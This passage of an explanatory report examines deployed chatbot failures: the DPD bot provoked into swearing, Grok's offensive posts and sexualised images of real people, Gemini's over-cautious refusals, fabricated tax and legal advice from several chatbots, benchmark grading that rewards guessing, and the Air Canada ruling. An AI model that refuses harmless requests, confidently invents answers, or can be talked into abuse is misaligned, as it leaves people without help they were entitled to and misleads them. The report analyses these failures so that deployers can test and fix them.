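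After xAI deleted the bad instructions, the posts that resulted from them were still on the web. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4, the new version, for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and could find the viral "MechaHitler" posts. xAI then changed the prompt again. Because the offensive name came from search results this time, even a better-behaved model could have repeated it.

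### DPD and customers who ask for abuse

Users rarely need technical skill to provoke a chatbot into producing offensive output. They may ask for it in the form of a joke or poem, or make each request a little more extreme than the last. The chatbot's training to follow instructions then conflicts with its training to stay polite.

In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel company DPD, got its support chatbot to swear and to criticise DPD in a haiku. Beauchamp had also asked it to recommend better delivery firms. In the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, Beauchamp describes the chatbot as useless at answering queries. One post about the incident drew 800,000 views in 24 hours.

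DPD said that it had used AI in its chat successfully for several years and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before. The screenshots show Beauchamp encouraging the chatbot, but this is consistent with DPD's account, since the update may have removed or weakened a limit without anyone noticing until a customer tested it. DPD did not explain what the update had changed, so other companies could learn little from its statement except to test a chatbot for bad language after every update as well as before launch.

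DPD disabled the AI part of the chat and began updating it. Customers could still reach staff by phone or WhatsApp, which made the shutdown less disruptive. A shop whose only support channel is its chatbot would find it harder to turn the chatbot off. Few companies go as far as DPD did. Of the 68 failures of all kinds that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed, 12% led to a complete shutdown, 19% led to a fix, and 69% led to no change in how the system ran.

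Deployers should expect abuse even from people who aren't trying to provoke anything. Dinan and colleagues cite research from the 2000s in which users were abusive in about one in ten conversations with chatbots. The rate may differ for a parcel company today, but some customers swear when a parcel is lost. There is no agreed best reply to abuse. In one experiment that Dinan and colleagues describe, avoiding the subject worked best at stopping real users from repeating the abuse. In a similar experiment, empathetic replies did better than generic avoidance.

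Another method replaces the model's reply with a stock sentence whenever a separate program detects offensive language from either the user or the model. Of the methods compared in a 2020 study, this was the most successful overall at preventing offensive replies. It suits a social chatbot better than a support desk. A customer who writes "my bloody parcel is late" needs to know where the parcel is, and a stock sentence about respectful language would only make things worse.

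### Grok's images of real people

Grok's image tool let users harm people outside the conversation. From December 2025, X users could tag Grok under a photograph of a real person and have it produce a sexualised version, often in public.

The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, an average of at least 200,000 a day. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

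Li and colleagues examined 499 public incidents involving systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and found that most of them harmed people other than the user. This weakens a common reason for treating provoked output as minor, which is that it stays within the session of the person who provoked it.

X first restricted the image tool to paying subscribers, who could still make the same pictures. It then announced measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* quotes the announcement, which applied the restriction to everyone, including subscribers. The second measure is better targeted because it restricts the harmful use and still allows other kinds of editing.

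In June 2026, IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. Blocking new requests does not remove existing images, so a company in this position also has to find and delete those.

Vergnolle, who has studied X's duties under European law, argues that the company deliberately removed Grok's limits, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, according to an outside estimate. A small team makes weak safeguards more likely, but it does not show why the company made its choices. Vergnolle also mentions accusations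 that Grok's training data included child sexual abuse material, and claims in a legal complaint that xAI had left out "industry-standard guardrails". These are allegations, and a court may not accept them.

### How regulators responded to the Grok images

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, was the first to act. It contacted X on January 5, gave it until January 9 to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on January 12 (Ofcom, 2026). The investigation concerns X's duties under the Online Safety Act, such as assessing the risk of illegal content before a major change to the service and taking such content down quickly. Ofcom examines whether the company took suitable steps, but does not order the removal of particular posts. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

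By October 14, 2026, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography that X was supposed to keep behind an age check, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. X corrected the fault, and Ofcom set aside the duties specific to children, without making a finding on those duties or on illegal content.

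The case depends on Grok being part of a social network, because the duties at issue apply to services where users can encounter what other users share. In February 2026, Ofcom (2026) also set out limitations of the Act in relation to AI chatbots. A company whose chatbot shows a picture only to the person who asked for it may therefore have different obligations for the same picture.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26, 2026, under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to X, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). X had already announced its restriction for all users, but an official told reporters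 that the Commission was not convinced by the company's measures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports that X has produced under the Act and found that none assessed Grok as a risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X offers Grok in three variants, so there is some room to dispute where the social network ends. The Commission had not settled the matter by early December 2026.

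An EU ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026, as an addition to the AI Act. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the text that lawmakers provisionally agreed in May bans placing a system on the market for this purpose or without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. The rule on safety measures is the one that matters for a general chatbot like Grok, which has many other uses.

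Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones. The objection is fair for X, since the Digital Services Act already covers very large platforms. But the new ban applies to AI systems in general, so it can also cover a small app with no social network attached. Its effect will depend largely on which measures regulators accept as "reasonable". Refusing every request to edit a photograph of a person would be safe, but it would also stop people from removing a stranger from a holiday picture.

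### Gemini and limits in the wrong place

In February 2024, Google had trouble with limits it had added to avoid causing offence. Its Gemini chatbot had a feature for generating images, including images of people, and some of the results were historically inaccurate. Three weeks after launching the feature, Google paused the generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the failure in a public post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024).

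Google had tuned the feature to avoid some known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. It also wanted requests for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, since its users live all over the world. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range makes no sense, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people from a particular historical setting.

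Varying the people in pictures was a reasonable aim, but the feature should have done so only when the user's request and historical facts did not settle who should appear. More training pictures would not have fixed this, because the fault was in how the feature applied the rule. Ordinary test requests would not have revealed the fault either, so Google's testers needed requests that called for one specific kind of person. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature's return.

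Raghavan also says that the model became much more cautious over time than Google had intended, and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. He adds that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse images of any particular group. Such a refusal can itself be offensive. If an image generator draws a family from one ethnic group but refuses to draw one from another, people in the second group may reasonably feel that the company regards them as a problem.

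### The cost of refusing harmless requests

Chatbots that refuse too much get less attention than chatbots that insult people, because a polite refusal is less interesting to share, but they still leave customers without an answer. The kettle shop's chatbot might decline to help someone who describes a scald in detail, or end the chat because a customer's surname looks like a swear word. Other chatbots might refuse to write an argument scene for a novelist or to explain to a teacher why a historical poster was racist.

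A developer can usually reduce a chatbot's offensive output by accepting more refusals of harmless requests, or the reverse, so neither error rate means much without the other. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request produces no offensive output but also refuses every harmless request. To measure both errors, a tester needs some requests that the chatbot should refuse and others that look similar but are harmless. Le Jeune and colleagues' collection for testing filters allows this kind of comparison. It pairs each of the 68 failed conversations with a version in which the chatbot's replies are corrected, so a filter that blocks everything catches all the failures but also blocks all the corrected conversations.

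The rates can also mislead if harmful requests are rare. Suppose the kettle shop's chatbot receives 100,000 messages a month, and in 100 of them the user tries to make it produce abusive text. The shop can choose between two settings.

| Setting | Attempts that produce abuse | Harmless messages refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: stops 80% of attempts, refuses 0.1% of harmless messages | 20 | about 100 |
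| Strict: stops 95% of attempts, refuses 1% of harmless messages | 5 | about 1,000 |

These figures are invented, but they show why a 1% refusal rate can be worse than it sounds. The strict setting prevents 15 more abusive replies a month but turns away about 900 more customers, or 60 for each abusive reply prevented. If most of those replies would have gone to pranksters who wanted a rude poem, the strict setting is probably the wrong choice for the shop, though the shop might disagree after one such reply reached 800,000 people.

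A strict limit on sexualised pictures of real people is easy to defend, because the victim did not make the request and cannot undo the result, while a user who can't edit a photograph loses some convenience. Being equally strict about every picture of a person would repeat Gemini's mistake, so it makes more sense to limit particular uses than to make the whole chatbot more cautious.

A deployer can also reduce the effect of a wrong refusal. The kettle shop's chatbot could ignore a customer's swearing and answer the question about the kettle, or decline the rude part of a request and do the rest. If it refuses, it can offer to transfer the customer to a member of staff, who will usually see in a few seconds that the customer with the scald needs help.

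## Wrong product and tax information

People rarely have a reason to check a plausible returns period or tax rate, so they may learn of a mistake only weeks later, when a shop refuses to take back a purchase, or years later, when a tax office reviews an old tax return. By then it is hard to work out what went wrong, because a chatbot can give the same false answer whether the relevant page was missing or out of date, or the chatbot misread it or guessed.

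### How an answer goes wrong

The British consumer group Which? has twice tested general assistants on everyday questions, and its examples cover the main causes of wrong answers. In September 2025, it put 40 questions to six AI tools. In a later test, it asked five free tools 15 questions about money.

The search may miss the right page or return one from another country. In the later test, Which? asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions and deliberately didn't say that the question came from the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited US websites. UK insurers generally want to know about any condition from at least the past two to five years, so someone who followed the answer could fail to declare an illness.

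The search may also return an outdated page on the right subject. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with Google's search results, quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT referred people with a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. An outsider can't tell whether such an answer came from an old web page or from the model's training text, which also goes out of date. A deployer can fix the first problem by deleting the old page, but the second requires a current page that the model will use.

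Some AI answers link to pages that are current but poor sources. ChatGPT linked to a Reddit discussion when Which? asked about council tax reductions, and AI Overviews linked to an Instagram video about ISAs (tax-free savings and investment accounts).

A model may also retrieve a good page and not follow it. In the September test, Copilot listed Which? itself as a source for a travel question, but ignored its advice and relied on other research. A link to a reputable source therefore doesn't prove that the answer agrees with it. Deployers use groundedness checks to catch such mismatches.

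Chatbots may also state a real rule but omit its conditions, and so apply it to people it doesn't cover. Some UK broadband customers can leave their contract without a penalty if the promised speed never arrives, but only if their provider has signed a voluntary code. AI Overviews and Meta AI told users that they could leave any contract. Copilot stated that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is delayed or cancelled. ChatGPT called travel insurance mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries, but the requirement applies only to people travelling on a visa, which UK residents don't need. The company chatbots studied by Liu and colleagues made similar omissions when several policies applied at once.

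Finally, the model may lack the information it needs and make something up. When Which? asked for the best savings rates on the market, ChatGPT named a product that doesn't exist.

One error in the September test began with a mistake in the question. Which? asked, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed this and gave advice that could lead someone to pay in more than the tax rules allow. Better retrieval would help only if the chatbot also checked the customer's figures against what it found.

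### Why small error rates add up

A chatbot can be good at every step and still give a fair number of wrong answers. Suppose the kettle shop measures four steps separately and gets the success rates below. The figures are invented.

| Step | Success rate | Answers that fail here, per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds the right page | 95% | 50 |
| The page is up to date | 97% | 29 |
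| The model reads it correctly | 96% | 37 |
| The model applies the rule to the customer's case | 95% | 44 |

If the steps fail independently, the share of right answers is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 84%. Perfecting any one step would raise that share to 88% at most. To get 95% of answers right, the shop would need each of the four steps to work about 98.7% of the time.

The failures probably aren't independent, since a question that is hard to search for may also be hard to answer. If all the failures fell on the same questions, 95% of answers would be right, compared with 83% if they never overlapped. The shop can't work out its chatbot's overall accuracy by testing the parts separately, so it also has to check finished answers against its policy.

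The table omits guessing because it determines what the customer sees after another step has failed. If the search finds nothing useful for 50 questions and the chatbot admits this for 40 of them, only 10 customers get a made-up answer. Admitting ignorance helps much less when the search returns an outdated page, because an old rule looks as definite as a current one and the model has no reason to doubt it.

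### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, traces fabrication to the two main stages of training. The researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. Spelling has patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, which someone sorts using the probabilities that the model gives them.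 Then:

false statements generated ≥ 2 × statements sorted wrongly − V/E − δ

The first two quantities are rates. V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. Both corrections are small for birthdays, because one date is right and 364 are wrong, and pretraining tends to keep δ low. So a model whose probabilities misclassify 10% of such statements will generate falsehoods at a rate of nearly 20% or more. There is a simpler estimate for facts with no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

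A shop's returns period, like a person's birthday, is an arbitrary fact. Nothing about a kettle implies 30 days rather than 28, and the rule may appear on only a handful of pages. A model without the shop's documents is therefore unlikely to state it correctly.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and the second stage of training, post-training, could in principle teach it to. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine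 gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to state the rule in the test's instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than saying "I don't know", which scores zero, only when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt cancels from both sides, leaving p > t, so the model does best by answering exactly when its confidence p exceeds the threshold t.

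For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces fabrication, but the usual grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. Their account leaves out errors caused by missing context, such as answering about mobile phones when the user meant a landline. The travel insurance answers are errors of this kind, since a model can be rightly confident of a rule that applies in another country.

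This argument about incentives does not establish how much of a particular chatbot's fabrication comes from grading, and a deployer can't change how the developer trained the model. But a deployer can use the scoring rule in its own tests. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalties in general benchmarks to real harm, because harm varies so much between uses. A tax office only has to judge the harm for its own use. If it decides that a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. A shop could reasonably set a lower threshold for questions about the colour of a kettle.

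### Scores on consumer and money questions

For the September test, Which? asked 40 questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Its researchers worked from a UK location and used a clean browser each time. Its experts marked the replies for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included whether a reply carried suitable warnings. AI Overviews appeared for only 28 of the questions, so there were 228 replies. In the later money test, Which? marked each reply out of 20 on five similar criteria.

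| Tool | Overall score, September 2025 | Overall score, money test | Accuracy score, money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested |

These are average marks, so an accuracy score of 58% doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. A reply with the right main point and one outdated tax rate could earn partial marks. The ranking of the tools isn't very reliable either, since Perplexity came first in September but joint last in the money test, which used different questions and a slightly different marking scheme.

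Google objected, correctly, that 15 questions are not a representative sample. OpenAI said that its own tests with search switched on gave different results from those in the money test. That is plausible, but Which? points out that tools often leave web search off by default, so many people may be using them without it. Both tests predate the models available in December 2026, so they are a poor guide to current error rates and more useful as a record of which questions produce errors. The tools did well in the money test on tips for paying off debt, how equity release works and the value of the state pension, where a search easily finds the answer.

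An answer can also cost the user money without containing a false statement. When Which? asked how to check a tax code and claim a refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity gave links to refund companies alongside the free government service. Such companies are notorious for charging high fees, and Which? had seen reports that some submit fraudulent claims. Which? had earlier found that ordinary search engines also showed advertisements for similar firms, which sold help with US visas.

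Which? also surveyed 4,189 UK adults that month. About half used AI to search the web, and nearly half of those trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, as did 65% of frequent users. These users may well have found the tools reliable on easy questions, which would make them less likely to check the answers to hard ones.

### Charlie and the Canadian audit

The Canada Revenue Agency launched a chatbot called Charlie in February 2020, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) explains that the original Charlie was rule-based and did not use a language model to compose new answers. It could answer only general questions and had no access to a taxpayer's account.

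The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports a small test of Charlie. The auditors asked it six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. It answered two correctly, and its replies tended to be brief, with little context. The auditors asked other public AI tools the same questions and report a single result for those tools, five correct answers out of six.

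Six questions give only a rough estimate of a tool's accuracy. A Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true accuracy rates reasonably consistent with a result. At the 95% level, that range is about 10% to 70% for Charlie's 2 out of 6 and about 44% to 97% for the other tools' 5 out of 6. The ranges overlap widely, and if Charlie and the other tools were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The intervals are also valid only if the questions are a random sample of what taxpayers ask, which is very unlikely with only two questions per subject.

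The headline of National Post's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025) goes on to call the chatbot "wrong most of the time". The audit is consistent with this claim, but equally consistent with a chatbot that gets most answers right.

The audit has much better evidence about human staff. Between February and May 2025, the auditors made 167 calls to the agency's contact centres and asked general questions. They also assessed a representative sample of recordings of real calls, some about the caller's own account.

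| Subject | Auditors' test calls, general questions | Real calls, general questions | Real calls, account questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% accurate | 50% accurate | 93% accurate |
| Benefits | 56% accurate | 89% accurate | 98% accurate |
| Business taxes | 54% accurate | 80% accurate | 71% accurate |

The 17% figure reported in the news is the lowest of nine and covers only general questions about individual taxes. General questions on all subjects make up around 20% of the calls that agents answer. The auditors asked only about tax, whereas a real caller may just want the contact details of another office. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the two columns of general questions.

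Auditor General Karen Hogan said the chatbot Charlie, at 33%, was "a little more accurate" than asking an agent about personal taxes, in a report carried by the Saskatchewan radio station CJME. But Charlie's score covers three subjects, while the agents' 17% covers only personal taxes. If agents answered two questions from each subject at the accuracy rates in the test calls, they would average about 2.5 right answers out of 6, or 42%. That is slightly better than Charlie's score, but a six-question test is too small to show that either is more accurate.

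Agents had little incentive to put accuracy first. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, completeness and accuracy counted for 9% of an agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule counted for 45%. The agency had reported accuracy and quality rates above 87% since 2019, based on its own reviews of recorded calls. In one review, the evaluator checked only one answer and marked the call as accurate, although the other answers were wrong.

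### The version that replaced Charlie

By October 2025, the agency already had a generative chatbot, one that runs on a language model. It drew on 6,000 of the agency's web pages, and the agency aimed to increase this to more than 18,000 by early November, according to Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary committee. Adding pages should let the chatbot answer more questions, but it also makes the right page harder to find, the problem that Stanley and Lettie describe. The agency upgraded Charlie to the generative system in November and reported about 90% accuracy in tests before release, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA’s $18 Million ‘Charlie’ Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*.

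The scores of 2 out of 6 and 90% can't be compared directly, because different people chose the questions and marked the answers. The 90% figure comes from the agency's own tests, and accuracy with real taxpayers is unverified. National Post reports that the old Charlie received over 430,000 questions about the agency's electronic services between February and April 2025. Even at 90% accuracy, that many questions would produce about 43,000 wrong answers.

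When National Post asked the new chatbot why it had cost $18 million, it replied that the context provided did not include this information and advised contacting the agency. Kalai and colleagues want tests to reward replies like this, which acknowledge missing information, but a single example is not evidence of a low error rate. The $18 million covers spending since 2018–19, so most of it went on the scripted version.

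The Government of Canada (2025) reported better results for a separate assistant, AI Answers, which covers many departments, including the revenue agency. It ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with additional instructions for particular departments. Answer accuracy was 94% in the first trial, 95% in the second and 96.7% in the third, while the number of web pages offering the service grew from 2 to 112. The trials included 7,851 questions, and experts evaluated 30% of them. Chance affects a sample this large far less than a test of six questions. However, the government was evaluating its own product, and accuracy on tax alone may be lower than on government services in general.

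Some AI experts told CFJC Today that it was risky for the agency to turn to AI when its human staff struggled to give accurate information. How serious that risk is depends on why the staff were wrong. If the agency's web pages are unclear or incomplete, a chatbot that relies on them will repeat the problem, but if staff rush because their scores depend on call length, a chatbot using the same pages could do better. Taxpayers' ombudsperson François Boileau was more favourable in June 2026, when he said the agency could make better use of AI chatbots to answer questions online, so long as people still made the decisions on taxpayers' accounts (The Canadian Press, *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation*, 2026).

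### A scripted chatbot at the US tax office

*Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, examines a US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chatbot for people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. The chatbot still relied on prepared answers at the time. In the first of two tests, auditors followed the on-screen buttons through 206 possible conversations and found that 29 responses (14%) needed improvement. Some contained a broken link, and one offered a tax form to download without explaining how to fill it in.

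They then typed 53 keywords into the search box. For 44 of them (83%), the chatbot either failed to recognise the keyword or gave an insufficient response. "Debit Card", for example, only returned the opening menu. Few of these failures were false statements about tax, and a taxpayer who gets the menu again at least knows that the question is unanswered, so the 83% should not be compared with error rates for chatbots that run on language models.

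The IRS had never assessed the chatbot's accuracy. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked users whether the information had helped, then told them the IRS was collecting the feedback to improve its service. IRS officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed this feedback. The IRS has since said it corrected the broken links and the chatbot's insufficient responses.

### MyCity in New York

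New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams, to help business owners check the city's rules. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud platform. In 2024, reporters from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, found that it gave businesses confidently worded advice to break the law.

The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts the main errors. The chatbot said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It told shops that they could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law prohibits this. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. These examples don't establish an error rate, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the search had failed or the model hadn't used the results. But the errors concern basic rules that many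 businesses need, so more careful testing before launch should have caught them.

The wrong answers also put people who had never used the chatbot at risk. An employer who followed the advice on tips would have gained money at the staff's expense until someone complained.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that the city kept the chatbot online and added a warning to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice". Adams promised to fix the problems and end up with "the best chatbot system on the globe". The city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. The warning conflicted with the chatbot's purpose, because business owners used it to find out what the law required of them and were now left to do that research themselves.

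Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that the city would scrap the chatbot, calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars. It was offline by February 4, about 22 months after the reporters published their first findings. The decision came during a search for budget savings, and a member of Mamdani's transition team had suggested cutting the chatbot after seeing the reporting. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* put spending on the wider MyCity project, an overhaul of the city's online services, at $100 million and concluded that the city had managed both the project and its contracts poorly.

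### Comparing chatbots with the people they replace

Human advice on tax is often wrong too, including in Canada. During the 2025 filing season, US government auditors made 91 unannounced visits to IRS walk-in centres. In 33% of them, staff did not give complete or accurate responses, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*. The testing was limited, according to the title of the audit itself, TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026).

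None of these tests had independent experts mark a current chatbot's and trained staff's answers to the same questions. The Canadian audit comes closest, but it asked the chatbots far too few questions. The results do suggest a way to divide work between chatbots and staff. Canadian agents answered 93% of account questions about individual taxes accurately, but they did worst on general questions about individual taxes. The agency's generative chatbot doesn't take account questions. According to Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services*, it answers general questions at any hour, and an assistant also acts as the first contact before a live agent.

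The quality of the human service also affects how cautious a chatbot should be. A strict confidence threshold makes sense if a chatbot that says "I don't know" sends the taxpayer to someone better informed. Suppose a chatbot has an 80% chance of being right about a personal tax question but withholds its answer because the threshold is 90%. If the taxpayer then phones a line that gets 17% of such questions right, they are more likely to get a wrong answer than if the chatbot had replied. Referring the taxpayer to the relevant official page would be safer than either option, if the page is clear.

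A human agent's misunderstanding affects that agent's callers, whereas an outdated page in a chatbot's collection can mislead everyone who asks about it. But the chatbot is easier to correct, because replacing the page can fix the answer for all later users, while a manager with hundreds of agents has to retrain them.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

The person who relied on a wrong answer bears most of the consequences. Canadians who file incorrectly after bad advice from a revenue agency call centre have no legal recourse, the tax lawyer David Rotfleisch said in a report on CJME's website. Someone misled by the agency's chatbot is unlikely to be treated better. Yet Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises complete and accurate information, as the Office of the Auditor General of Canada points out. The auditors also found that when the agency's reviewers identified a wrong answer in a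 recorded call, nobody acted to correct it with the caller, who could then file a return based on advice the agency knew was wrong.

Customers of a private company may have a stronger claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal ordered the company to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about the airline's fares. That case concerned the company's own terms. It is less clear that a shop should pay when its chatbot wrongly explains the tax on an import, because the shop does not set the tax rules.

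Companies that make general assistants expect users to check the answers. Responding to Which?, OpenAI said that ChatGPT isn't a substitute for a licensed financial adviser, Microsoft said that its AI services aren't meant to replace professional advice, and Google pointed to the reminders in its products to double-check information. These warnings are sensible, but people often turn to a chatbot because they can't afford an adviser or don't know where to look. Which? notes that consumers can't yet get compensation from AI firms for inaccurate advice, though a review commissioned by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has considered the possibility.

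*NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) describes a rule that New York City's Mamdani administration proposed in October 2026. Companies would have to disclose that a customer service system is automated and offer the option of talking to a person. The system would also have to give help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and avoid repeatedly sending people to useless menus or giving irrelevant or incorrect answers. The rule is aimed at businesses, so it would probably not have covered MyCity.

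## Promises the chatbot was not authorised to make

A shop sets its prices and returns policy, but not the tax on an import. So customers who get a wrong answer about prices or returns from the shop's chatbot may expect the shop to honour it, though few courts have ruled on whether it must.

### Misstatements, inventions and deals

A chatbot can misstate an existing policy, such as the kettle shop's returns period. It can also invent a policy or agree to a deal. Misstatements have the same causes as other wrong answers.

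When a chatbot invents a policy, it is usually answering a question that the deployer's documents don't cover. For example, a customer might ask whether a shop will replace a kettle whose lid cracked in the dishwasher. If the shop has no rule about dishwashers, the chatbot may make one up.

In a deal, the customer proposes the terms and the chatbot accepts them, with no built-in way to check whether the shop would want the sale. A customer who helped write the promise may find it harder to claim they were misled.

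Staff can still refuse to pay what a text-only chatbot promised, but if the chatbot has a refund tool and pays at once, the shop has to ask for the money back. Some actions are hard to reverse. If a chatbot wrongly cancels a seat on a full flight, the airline may resell it within minutes. A chatbot that applies a wrong rule can also make hundreds of payments before anyone checks the accounts.

### Air Canada's bereavement fare

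The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a company chatbot's false statement. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in their immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the reply linked to a page with the airline's bereavement policy, which did not allow requests after travel.

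Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way. No evidence suggests that the employee discussed late applications. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on November 17. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay the refund. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted.

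The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

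Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the airline's terms of carriage, but did not supply the relevant part. That defence failed for lack of evidence, so a company that produces its terms might do better.

Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove five things.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
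| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's rule contradicted the airline's own page |
| Air Canada was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

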